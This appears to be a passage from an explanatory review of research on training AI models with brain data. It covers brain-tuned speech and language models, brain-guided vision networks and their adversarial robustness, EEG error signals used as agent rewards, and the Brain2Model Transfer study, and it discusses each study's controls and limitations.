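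The same process could link pride or shame to ideas that evolution never anticipated, such as a scientific reputation.

If Byrnes is right, recording the cortex would mainly capture what a person has learned, such as the concept of a spider, and would miss the rules that guided the learning, which would lie in the wiring and cell types of structures beneath the cortex. fMRI can reach these structures, but each voxel averages over many cells of different types. Marblestone therefore wants wiring maps that also show which molecules are present at each synapse. These maps could reveal how many kinds of reward signal exist and which regions each one trains. He proposes mapping a whole mouse brain, the human steering subsystem and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He thinks hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars would pay for substantial progress.

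Animal studies offer some support for the theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine-releasing neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. A 2023 study that Marblestone cites found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. But these regions also help control hunger, body temperature and sleep, which might require many cell types even if the theory is wrong.

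The weakest part of the argument is the step from the brain to AI. Language models learned language without the social instincts that help children learn it. Marblestone himself says a highly capable AI might need only a few innate drives, such as curiosity, and that the main reason to study the steering subsystem is to learn how to give AI good motives. He also says brain maps would probably arrive too late to matter if AI transforms the world within a few years, although he guesses that this transformation is closer to ten years away.

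Marblestone still sees a use for recordings of the cortex. He likes gwern's idea of training a network to match people's brain responses, and would add this to an image classifier's ordinary training. The label "cat" only identifies one category, while a person's brain response might also show which other animals their brain treats as similar to a cat.

### What AI can learn without brain data

People already write down a great deal of their reasoning in proofs, arguments, code and worked answers. A mental process that affects what people do leaves traces in their behaviour, so a model may be able to infer it from enough examples.

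Suppose people solve one type of puzzle 90% of the time and another type 60% of the time. A researcher would need about 15 answers to each type before the difference in scores was twice its standard error. Now suppose that a brain signal of doubt appears on 20% of attempts at the easier type and 80% of attempts at the harder one. About four recordings of each type would then be enough. More answers would reveal the same thing as the recordings, but would require more attempts. Whether the recordings are worthwhile depends on their price. Mineault and colleagues concentrate on processes that people use rarely or in private, because there may never be enough behaviour to learn those from.

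AI can also learn without imitating people, from results that a computer can check. Software can verify a proof written in the formal language Lean, so developers can reward a model for each correct proof and let it find its own methods. In the interview with Patel, Marblestone, who is on Lean's board, expected this approach to keep working. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem. A model that learns from results can also discover methods that nobody uses, which no recording of a human brain could teach it.

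This argument is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. No program can verify that a new theory is worth pursuing or that a conversation comforted a grieving friend, and the same is true of much of the "cognitive dark matter" list. If brain data has a special role, it is more likely in these areas than in solving equations.

Critics can also point to what the AI researcher Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson" in 2019. *Accepting "the bitter lesson" and embracing the brain's complexity*, an article by a group of neuroscientists in The Transmitter, summarises it as the observation that general methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat solutions designed by hand for particular problems. Mineault and colleagues reply that they would use brain data as one more training signal for the same general methods, rather than build human thought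 into a model by hand. That answers the objection in principle, but those methods have succeeded because they were trained on enormous datasets, and 500 hours of recordings is tiny by comparison.

The most serious objection is that sensors can miss signals that exist in the brain. Donoso's argument gets much of its appeal from the richness of $B$, but a model would receive only $B^*$. In the dataset that Xiao and colleagues used, people usually judged a conclusion within one to three seconds. fMRI, at one image every two seconds, would capture only one or two images in that time. EEG is fast enough but records deep reward regions poorly. Sensors outside the skull are therefore poor at recording the signals that CoTHB and RLHB need most.

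Donoso replies that AI training can tolerate more noise than a BCI can, because a model can learn from patterns shared by many people. This is reasonable for signals that most people produce in response to the same material. But averaging across people removes information specific to one person at one moment, such as whether a student was guessing, and that is the kind of information brain data was supposed to add to text.

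Mineault and colleagues suggest a way to compare brain recordings with other types of data, using games such as chess, the negotiation game Diplomacy and the navigation game Sea Hero Quest. Many people already play these games, so ordinary behavioural data is plentiful. Smaller groups could play them while researchers tracked their eyes, asked them to think aloud or recorded their brains. Researchers could then train copies of one model, adding a different type of data to each. The brain recordings would justify their cost only if they improved the model more than the same money spent on eye tracking or spoken explanations.

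## Does brain data improve speech and language models?

Several groups have further trained speech or text models on people's brain responses to stories, then tested whether the models got better at ordinary tasks. Small models often did. But on the tasks that improve most, a speech model gains about as much from learning to match the internal activity of a text model, which requires no brain scans.

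### How brain-tuning works

Brain-tuning starts from a finished model and a set of fMRI scans of people listening to stories. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), each training step works like this:

1. The model receives ten seconds of a story: the two seconds in which the scanner took one image, and the eight seconds before. The earlier sound allows for the delay in blood flow.
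2. The model turns the clip into a series of internal vectors (lists of numbers), and an added layer averages them.
3. A linear map turns the average into a predicted response at each of about 30,000 points in the auditory and language areas of the cortex.
4. The training software compares the prediction with the scan, then adjusts both the map and the model to reduce the error.

The error for one scan is

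$$L_{\text{brain}} = \frac{1}{V}\left\lVert W\bar{h}_\theta - r \right\rVert^2$$

where $r$ contains the recorded responses at $V$ points, $\bar{h}_\theta$ is the averaged internal activity and $W$ is the linear map. If training changed only $W$, the result would be an ordinary encoding model. Brain-tuning also changes $\theta$, the model's own weights. Researchers then discard $W$ and keep the model.

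Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a brain-tuned model also does better at ordinary tasks. A probe is a simple linear classifier that they train on the model's internal activity while keeping the model fixed.

### The first attempt, in 2019

In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) tuned BERT, a text model with about 110 million parameters, to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. The participants read one word at a time for about 43 minutes, nine in an fMRI scanner and eight under MEG. Tuning improved BERT's predictions of scans from parts of the chapter it had not trained on. A version tuned on one person also predicted the other participants' scans better than the original BERT did.

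The team tested two tuned versions on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. In the version tuned first on MEG and then on fMRI, most scores moved by half a point or less. The largest gain, from 61.0 to 65.4, was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but that test has only 277 questions, so the gain is about 12 more correct answers. The version tuned on everyone's data at once lost more than a point on three tests.

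The researchers used scores published by the software company Hugging Face for the original BERT, so differences in test conditions could explain some of the changes. They also had no shuffled control. They concluded that tuning "may or may not be helping" with language tasks.

### Gains in speech models

The best evidence of gains on ordinary tasks comes from Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. They tuned three speech models of about 90 million parameters each: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper (the part that processes sound). They tuned a separate copy of each model on brain recordings from each of eight people, who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories.

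On a story held back from training, the tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT predicted activity in language regions about 30% better than the originals. Whisper showed no significant gain there, and no model improved in the primary auditory cortex. The team then tried six ordinary tasks, using datasets that played no part in the tuning:

| Task | Effect of brain-tuning |
|---|---|
| Identify which phonemes occur in a clip | Better, among the largest gains |
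| Identify a sentence's phonetic type | Better, among the largest gains |
| Recognize one of 35 spoken words | Better |
| Choose the action a request calls for, out of 46 | Better |
| Transcribe speech (wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT only) | Better |
| Recognize a speaker's emotion | Slightly better in one model, slightly worse in two |

The content of the scans mattered. A control model trained on shuffled scans, taken from other parts of the stories, generally did worse than the original model. Training wav2vec 2.0 further on the stories' audio, without the scans, changed almost nothing.

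The two largest gains came on tasks about sound, although the paper describes the result as better "semantic understanding". Classifying phonetic type, for instance, means distinguishing sentences written to bring out a speaker's dialect from sentences written to cover many phonemes in few words. The request task depends more on meaning, because the model has to link "wake me up at eight o'clock" with setting an alarm.

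The probe results also make it hard to tell what the models gained, because Moussa and colleagues averaged the scores over all 12 layers of each model. If the best layer scores 80 before and after tuning while the other 11 rise from 60 to 66, the average rises from about 62 to 67. An engineer who uses only the best layer would still gain nothing.

Whisper's results suggest the same thing. Its original encoder often scored close to chance on the probes, and tuning improved its scores substantially. But the full Whisper model transcribes speech well, so the encoder must already have contained a lot of information about phonemes and words. Tuning probably made that information easier to extract with a linear probe, which can be useful but is different from teaching the model something new. The transcription test is better evidence on this point because the team retrained the whole model for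 the task instead of relying on a probe.

### A text model in place of a brain

If brain recordings contain knowledge that ordinary data lacks, they should be a better training target than anything made from ordinary data. Moussa and colleagues tested this by replacing the brain scans used to tune wav2vec 2.0 with the internal activity of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter text model, as it processed the same stories. On the two tasks with the largest gains, the Llama-tuned version did slightly better than the brain-tuned one.

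Results on the other tasks favour brain data more. Brain-tuning improved performance on all of them except emotion recognition, while Llama-tuning did not help. Brain-tuned models also generally beat versions tuned to match a larger speech model. The scans may therefore have contributed something that these two substitutes did not, though the gains were smaller than on the two phonetic tasks.

*BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with another small speech model, WavLM, using 18 to 20 hours of fMRI from each of three people. Low-rank adaptation trained only 166,000 added weights and left the model's own 68 million fixed. Brain-tuning improved predictions of brain activity by 12.5% on average, compared with 11.1% for tuning on features from a 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The difference is small for a study with only three participants, and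 predicting brain activity is the test on which tuning on scans should have the greatest advantage.

In the same study, Vattikonda and colleagues used probes to measure how much WavLM's activity revealed about the meaning of each spoken word. By the output layer, the brain-tuned and LLaMA-tuned models scored about the same. The brain-tuned model reached this level without any transcripts, but the researchers did not test it on ordinary tasks. Tuning on the whole cortex also made the later layers less informative about sound and worsened predictions in early auditory areas. Language areas contain far more voxels than early auditory areas and so account for most of the error that training reduces. Tuning on the auditory cortex alone gave better early auditory predictions.

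### More people, other sounds and other languages

Moussa and Toneva trained one model on three people at once, with about 16 hours of stories from each. Their main result is that this tuning improved predictions of a new person's brain responses. Researchers normally make these predictions by fitting a separate linear map to that person's scans. With the tuned model, a fifth of the scans (about 1.3 hours for someone with 6.4 hours of recordings) gave predictions as good as the original model's with all of them. With the full set, the tuned model's predictions were up to 50% better than the original's.

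These savings help neuroscientists who study many people for a short time each, but they do not mean that an AI developer needs only a fifth as much brain data to improve a model. The study reports that gains on ordinary tasks grew with the hours of recordings, but it tested only the two phonetic tasks and had no shuffled control. With all the data, the brain-tuned model matched one tuned on Llama 2. The Llama version took about ten hours to train on two graphics processors, and the brain-tuned version took about six but also relied on roughly 48 hours of scans.

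Pooling data from several people worked less well in *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* (Freteault, Le Clei and colleagues, 2025). The team tuned SoundNet, a network of only 2.5 million parameters that recognizes everyday sounds, on fMRI data from six people watching *Friends*. They trained on three seasons (28 hours) and tested on a fourth. Models tuned on one person often matched or beat those tuned on the group, both at predicting brain activity and at other tasks. The studies used different networks and amounts of data per person, so they do not show which approach is better.

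Freteault and colleagues then tested their models on HEAR, a large public benchmark of sound tasks. Brain-tuning gave consistent gains, mainly on tasks with little training data, where the tiny SoundNet performed about as well as the best models of any size. An extra training signal should help most on these tasks, because a model with plenty of labelled examples can learn what it needs directly from them.

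Brain-tuning has also helped with languages other than English. Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on brain recordings of bilingual people reading stories in English and Chinese (*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*). They tested the tuned models in the participants' two languages and in several that the participants did not speak fluently, and the models did better than the originals on most language tasks. Gains beyond the recorded languages would fit the idea that people and multilingual models both represent meaning in a form that languages share. However, comparing the tuned models only with the originals can't show whether the brain responses caused the gains or extra training on the same stories would have done as well.

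### Training a model to predict the brain badly

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove brain information from language models instead of adding it. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, BERT and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Their scans came from eight people reading the Harry Potter chapter and six reading 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme.

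Each model had two outputs during training. One continued its usual job of predicting words in the stories. The other predicted the reader's brain activity, and it learned to do this as well as it could. But the software reversed the training signal that passed from the brain output back into the model, so the model itself changed in whatever way made the prediction harder. In simplified form, each step was

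$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(0.1\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{text}} - 10\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{brain}}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The minus sign before the brain term is the reversal. The two weights differ so much because the losses themselves are on different scales.

This kind of training could damage a model even if the scans carried no useful information. To control for this, Merlin and Toneva trained control models by the same procedure, including the reversal, but with the fMRI images in scrambled order. They kept a participant's pair of models only if the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control and the two predicted words about equally well. For BERT and the Harry Potter scans, six of the eight participants met both criteria.

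The team ran probes on more than 200 datasets covering five areas: syntax (sentence structure), semantics (meaning), morphology (word forms), discourse (links between sentences) and reasoning. Averaged over all models and both sets of scans, the misaligned models did significantly worse than the controls overall. None of the five areas showed a significant drop in this average, but some did for particular models:

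| Model | Scans | Overall result | Areas with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Harry Potter | Worse | All five |
| BERT | *Moth* stories | Worse | Syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2 | Harry Potter | Worse, but just short of significance | None |
| GPT-2 | *Moth* stories | Inconsistent | None |
| Llama | Harry Potter | Worse | Syntax, semantics |
| Llama | *Moth* stories | Worse | Syntax, morphology |

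No area improved consistently. In GPT-2 with the *Moth* scans, the reversal had removed less of the brain alignment to begin with.

These results show little about how large the damage is. The team ran every probe six times with different random starting points and counted a "win" when one model's scores were significantly higher. A significant difference of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of ten points, and even a tiny difference can be significant if the six runs agree closely.

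### Lost brain information or lost language information?

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is crucial for linguistic competence. The scrambled control supports part of this conclusion because it rules out general damage from the reversal, but it does not rule out more specific damage.

Suppose some voxels respond more strongly to sentences with plural subjects, and one value in the model's activity tracks whether the subject is plural. Training the model to make those voxels harder to predict will shrink or obscure that value, so a probe for plural subjects will do worse. Scrambled scans have no such link to the text, so training the control on them shouldn't remove the value. The brain data would then only have picked out a useful feature of language, which eye movements or reading times might also have picked out. Training a model to predict one of those less accurately would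 make a better control.

In addition, the models had learned from text everything they later lost. BERT had never trained on a brain scan before the experiment, yet its activity already predicted brain responses. The study is good evidence that the information a language model shares with the brain is useful for language, but it can't show that scans contain useful information that text lacks.

Even the claim about competence needs qualifying, because the misaligned models could still predict words in the stories about as well as the controls. Apparently, either word prediction did not require what the models lost, or they retained it in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

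Other evidence suggests that language ability and brain alignment rise and fall together because both depend on the same features. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) set to zero a small group of parameters that mattered across languages in six multilingual models. The models' predictions of fMRI from 112 people listening to a story then became 60% worse. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 audio models and found that those better at ordinary sound tasks also tended to predict brain activity better. Brain alignment can therefore improve as a by-product of ordinary training.

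Merlin and Toneva also brain-tuned the same models in the usual direction, which is the more relevant test for AI developers. The tuned models outperformed the scrambled controls in all six combinations of model and scans, but this comparison is confounded because only the controls had gone through reversal training. The tuned models performed significantly better than the original models in four of the six combinations, though they had also received extra training in predicting words. A model tuned on scrambled scans without reversal would separate these effects.

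### An attempt to improve moral reasoning

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried brain-tuning on a problem closer to AI safety. They used fMRI scans of people judging moral scenarios, such as accidental and intentional harm. They fine-tuned three related text models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on these scans, on written examples from the ETHICS moral-judgement benchmark, or on both.

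Adding the scans did not consistently improve performance on ETHICS. The larger version of BERT gained up to 2.5 percentage points, but this was within the margin of error. Larger models generally did better whether or not they had trained on scans.

The tuned models also did not predict brain activity significantly better than the originals, so the training seems to have put little brain information into them. The null result shows that this method did not work on these scans, but it is weak evidence about whether a model that did absorb such information would make better moral judgements. The experiment by Xiao and colleagues with logic problems, described earlier, had more success.

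### Small and old models

Most of the models in these experiments were small and several years old when researchers tuned them, and they are much further behind the leading models of late 2026.

| Study | Main models | First released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | BERT | 2018 | 110 million |
| Moussa and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Whisper encoder | 2020–2022 | About 90 million each |
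| Vattikonda and colleagues | WavLM | 2021 | 68 million in the layers used |
| Moussa and Toneva | wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT | 2020–2021 | About 90 million each |
| Freteault and colleagues | SoundNet | 2016 | 2.5 million |
| Merlin and Toneva | BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.2 | 2018–2024 | 110 million to about 1 billion |

The billion-parameter Llama was small even when Meta released it, two months after a version with 405 billion parameters. Researchers have brain-tuned larger models. Ying and colleagues, for example, used the 20-billion-parameter part of Qwen3-Omni, but they scored it on how well it predicted brain activity.

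Brain data may help large models less than small ones. Moussa and colleagues found that, with the amount of brain data fixed, gains on ordinary tasks shrank as models grew. A tuned HuBERT performed nearly as well as an untuned version with more than three times as many parameters, so a developer could have gotten a similar improvement by using the bigger model. Merlin and Toneva still found gains at a billion parameters, where their tuned Llama beat the original with both sets of scans.

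A frontier model would be a much harder test because it has been trained on far more text than Llama 2, whose internal activity was enough to match the largest gains from brain-tuning. Any remaining benefit would have to come from information that brain responses contain and that text on this scale lacks.

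## Does brain data improve vision models and learning agents?

Vision can be studied in animals, so researchers have trained vision networks on recordings of individual neurons as well as on fMRI. In most of these studies, the training improves recognition of ordinary photographs slightly or not at all. Several of the networks are more accurate on noisy or deliberately altered images, but training on shuffled recordings or blurring the images gives part of the same benefit.

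### Weighting photographs by brain activity

Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018), in *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, used fMRI from one person who had looked at 1,386 photographs. They built classifiers to decide whether a photograph showed a person, an animal, a building or food. For each photograph, they first measured how confidently a separate classifier could recognize the category from the scan alone. This confidence, $c$, then set the penalty for a mistake on that photograph:

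$$\text{loss} = \max\left(0,\ (1+c)(1-z)\right)$$

Here $z$ is positive when the image classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The loss for a mistake on a photograph with a $c$ of 0.9 is almost twice the loss for the same mistake on a photograph with no brain data, where $c$ is zero. Once trained, the classifier uses only images.

The weights improved accuracy in all four categories. The gains were large when the classifier used hand-designed image features, but smaller with features from AlexNet, a 2012 neural network. Fong and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's features already contained some of the information in the scans.

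The gains also depended on which brain regions supplied the weights. With hand-designed features, 63 of the 64 combinations that included a region responsive to bodies did better than average at recognizing people. Uneven weights alone would not produce that pattern. But the photographs with high weights tended to be clear pictures of a single object, which volunteers could have identified without having their brains scanned.

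### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack makes a small, calculated change to an image so that a network misclassifies it. People often can't see the change. The attacker looks for the change $\tau$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\lVert\tau\rVert \le \epsilon} L\left(f(x+\tau),\, y\right)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the network, $L$ the network's error and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to withstand such attacks. Researchers often measure it by the smallest change that succeeds.

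Attacks work because tiny changes add up. Suppose a network scores an image by multiplying each of 1,024 pixels by either 0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction is harmful changes the score by 1,024 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.03. A network can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail under attack.

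In a 2019 study, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier using similarities between the mouse cortex's responses to different images. Under the heaviest random noise, it classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without brain data. Networks trained on shuffled similarities, or on similarities from another vision network, scored in between.

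The table shows how much an attacker had to change the pixels of a typical image to fool each network. The unit is one of the 255 steps between black and white.

| Extra training | Change needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 steps |
| Similarities from another vision network | 0.71 steps |
| Random similarities | 0.77 steps |
| Similarities from mouse cortex | 0.87 steps |
| Adversarial training | 7.4 steps |

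Random similarities gave more than half of the improvement that mouse data gave. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, gave far more protection without any recordings, but it mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. Li and colleagues report that it does much worse when the attacker's limit applies to the total change rather than the change to each pixel. The mouse-trained network improved under both limits.

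### Structured noise

Federer and colleagues trained a small network, CORnet-Z, on photographs from 100 categories and on recordings from 392 neurons in three anaesthetised monkeys. The neurons were in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. The recordings improved the network's accuracy modestly, but shuffled recordings improved it almost as much.

The networks' mistakes followed the same pattern. The table shows the share of mistakes in which the network still chose the right broad group, such as mistaking a hamster for a mouse.

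| Extra training target | Mistakes in the right group |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| Monkey V1 | 23.9% |
| Shuffled monkey V1 | 23.9% |
| Random numbers with the recordings' mean and variance | 23.7% |
| Random numbers with a mean ten times as high | 22.6% |

A short calculation suggests why some random numbers helped and others didn't. The training target for each pair of images was the similarity between two lists of responses, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. For two lists of random numbers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the similarity is roughly

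$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

The monkey data's mean of 0.495 and standard deviation of 0.582 give 0.42. A mean of 5 with the same standard deviation gives 0.99. A target of 0.99 trains the network to respond to all images in nearly the same way, while a target of 0.42 trains it to respond differently to different images, which can help whether or not the target came from a monkey.

Federer and colleagues found more varied activity in the brain-trained networks, but variety can't be the whole explanation because it kept increasing at settings where accuracy fell.

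### Coarse vision as protection

Another possible explanation is that brain-trained networks rely less on fine detail. Researchers describe detail by its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across an image. Broad shapes appear at low frequencies and fine texture at high ones.

*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the mouse-trained network and a monkey-trained one. The monkey-trained network follows the method of *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), which trained one network both to classify images and to predict V1 responses. The 2021 paper tested its network on 14 kinds of image damage. In the 2023 tests, mouse data raised the average change needed for a successful attack from 1.34 to 3.09 brightness steps, and monkey data raised it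 from 1.93 to 2.64. These attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer, which takes a larger change than producing any wrong answer.

The researchers then combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another and checked which image the network identified. The ordinary network switched to the low-frequency image once the mixture included the lowest 53% of that image's frequency range. The mouse-trained network switched at 37%, so it relied more on broad shapes. Monkey data made a smaller difference, lowering the switching point from 43% to 38%.

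Mice have poor eyesight, which probably explains the difference. A typical mouse V1 neuron responds best to 0.04 cycles per degree of the visual field, and each image in the mouse experiment was 67.5 degrees high, so the neuron's preferred frequency was 2.7 cycles per image (0.04 × 67.5). The equivalent figure for the monkeys is about 16 (2.43 × 6.7).

Engineers can make a network rely on coarse image features without using mouse brain data. Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network and trained it on small colour photographs. It became about as robust as several networks designed for robustness. Beyond a certain strength, the blur made the network worse at classifying damaged images.

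*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that a model relying only on low frequencies, the coarse parts of an image, had no resistance to a standard adversarial attack. The monkey-trained network became more robust with a much smaller shift towards low frequencies, so the 2023 team suspects that monkey V1 supplied other useful features.

### Recordings from later visual areas

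V1 passes its signals through a series of areas that ends in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which is important for recognizing objects. *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design* (Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Joel Dapello and colleagues based on both ends of this pathway. In one project, they gave networks a front end that imitates V1, which made the networks more robust to altered images. In another, they trained networks to match recordings from monkey IT cortex, which made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks and their behavior more like that of primates.

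The V1 front end used fixed filters and random noise and was not trained directly on recordings. The filters favour certain spatial frequencies, much as blurring does. Noise can make a network look more robust than it is because it disrupts the attacker's calculation, but an attacker can often overcome this by averaging over many runs.

Even perfect imitation of IT neurons might not make a vision model more robust than adversarial training does. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) searched for small pixel changes that would disturb individual IT neurons in monkeys, and reports that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as those neurons. The monkey's perception could still be more robust than any single neuron, since it depends on many neurons at once.

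The best-controlled evidence comes from human scans. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that were each trained to match fMRI from one of seven visual areas. Networks matched to later areas withstood adversarial attacks better than those matched to V1. The brain-guided networks also beat an ordinary network, one trained on random signals and two trained on scans paired with the wrong images, so the content of the scans mattered. Federer and colleagues had instead found that recordings from later areas of monkey cortex lowered accuracy, but they used much less data and did not test such attacks.

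Shao and colleagues also tested the spatial-frequency explanation. People recognize objects mainly from a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, and the networks' reliance on this band correlated with their robustness at 0.98. The researchers then trained new networks to rely on the band by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. These networks became easier to fool, which is evidence against the band causing the robustness. Training networks to rely on low frequencies changed which frequencies they used far more than brain data had, but made them only a little more robust. Reliance on low frequencies can therefore explain only a modest part of the benefit from human scans.

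Shao and colleagues suspect that brain data instead changes how a network arranges images, so that different pictures of a dog lie closer together and further from pictures of cats. Earlier work with the same networks found that teaching only the coarse arrangement was enough to give a similar benefit. Researchers might be able to get this coarse arrangement from people's answers about images. Federer and colleagues cite an experiment by Peterson and colleagues in which labels that recorded people's uncertainty about images also made networks more robust to attacks. Comparing brain scans with people's answers at equal cost would show whether the scans add any benefit.

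### How EEG drift produced a false result

In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues reported unusually accurate decoding of images from EEG in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*. Six people looked at 50 images from each of 40 categories, for half a second each. A network identified the category from the EEG about 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The team then trained an image network to reproduce the first network's EEG features, and used it to classify images without EEG.

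The order of the images caused the problem. Each person saw all 50 images of a category in one 25-second block, and the team drew both training and test examples from the same blocks. EEG signals drift slowly as electrodes settle and people tire. A network could therefore use the drift to tell when an example was recorded and infer its category from that.

In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, a team at Purdue University repeated the experiment with the images in random order, and accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. When the team replaced the EEG features with a random code for each category, the image classifier did as well or better. The original group disputed the criticism, but the random codes show that its image classifier did not need information from a brain.

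Shuffling the category labels would not have exposed this mistake, because it also breaks their link with time. Accuracy would have fallen even if the network had learned only the drift. The images have to appear in random order during the recording itself.

### Modern vision models

The table compares the studies by how well their results survive the available controls.

| Study | Recordings | Network | Result against controls |
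|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and colleagues, 2018 | Human fMRI | Classifier using ready-made features | Gains depended on the brain region, but volunteers' ratings might work too |
| Spampinato and colleagues, 2017 | Human EEG | Image network trained on EEG features | Random codes did as well or better |
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | Mouse V1 | ResNet18 and ResNet34 | Nearly half the gain against attacks remained |
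| Federer and colleagues | Monkey V1 | CORnet-Z and VGG-16 | Almost no gain remained |
| Shao and colleagues, 2026 | Human fMRI | Convolutional network | Gains beat random signals and mismatched scans |

None of these studies shows that brain data gives an advantage over a large modern vision model. ResNet18 and VGG-16 are about a decade old, and most of the tests used small images. Running the same controls on a current model would settle the question.

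Training on brain data may bring little gain in ordinary accuracy, because networks have evidently improved without becoming more like the brain's IT cortex. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that networks have become worse at modelling IT cortex as they have become better at recognizing objects.

Robustness has no simple relationship with brain similarity either. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that robust networks' preferred spatial frequencies were closer to those of monkey V1. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with later areas of monkey visual cortex and found no improvement in similarity. The November 2026 paper *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned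 categorization* found that robustness does not necessarily make networks categorize images as people do.

Models can also gain some brain-like behaviour without training on brain data. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing fine detail from images makes models' answers more like people's. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes a front end that predicts responses in V2, the visual area after V1, unusually well. Adding it to deeper networks improved their recognition of images unlike those in training. In such cases, brain recordings can still help researchers choose a good design.

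### Brain signals as a reward

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as a program that moves a robot arm. When a person watches an agent make an obvious mistake, their EEG usually shows a characteristic response within about half a second. A decoder can estimate from this response whether the last action looked wrong, and if so, the training software can lower the agent's reward. The robot arm mentioned earlier learned faster with this kind of signal, but the person could also have signaled mistakes by pressing a button.

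Suppose a decoder is right 75% of the time, both when an action is a mistake and when it isn't. If 10% of actions are mistakes, then in 1,000 actions the decoder will flag 75 of the 100 mistakes but also 225 good actions, so three-quarters of its warnings will be false. Combining several people's signals would help, but a majority vote would need 15 independent signals to reach 98% accuracy, which one person might match by carefully pressing a button.

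| | EEG error signal | Button press |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Often wrong about a single action | Close to the person's own judgement |
| Delay | About half a second, plus decoding | Usually under a second |
| Cost | Headset, setup and often calibration for each user | A cheap button |
| Effort | Watching | Watching and pressing |

The EEG signal is most useful when pressing a button is difficult, for example because the person is paralysed or has both hands busy. It might also record reactions to a long series of small errors that nobody would bother to report. The proposal to reward language models with raters' brain signals is harder to justify, because the raters already give explicit answers.

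### Brain2Model Transfer

Brain data can also shape an agent's internal activity instead of its reward. *Brain2Model Transfer* (Aquino, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a memory task and a driving task.

In the memory task, six people with epilepsy watched a sequence of images and accepted or rejected each one. Only one image was the target at a time. Once a person accepted it, the target changed to a second image, and then back again. Electrodes implanted for the patients' treatment recorded 371 neurons over 17 sessions, mostly in the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, a region involved in controlling behaviour.

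The researchers compressed the neural activity into seven numbers for each moment. They then trained a recurrent network on the same task, with an extra loss for each moment $i$:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}}$$

$S_{ij}$ measures how well the brain's seven numbers at moment $i$ match seven numbers inside the network at moment $j$. The loss is low when numbers from the same moment match better than numbers from different moments. With three moments and equal scores for every match, the loss is 1.10. If the same-moment match scores 2 and the other two score 0, the loss falls to 0.24.

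With the best of ten strengths for this extra loss, the network got 98.7% of new decisions right, compared with 96.7% without brain data, or about 60% fewer mistakes. At every strength, the brain-trained network also approached its final accuracy sooner. The paper describes this as faster learning but does not quantify the speedup. When random noise replaced the brain data, the network did worse than with no extra target.

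The noise control is weak because real neural activity has patterns in time that random noise lacks. The compression method also used the timing within each step as a guide, so its seven numbers may partly encode that timing. Moving recordings from one step to another would preserve the timing information while removing the link to the person's decisions. Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that structured noise could explain some of the gain and recommend tests with rearranged or synthetic neural data.

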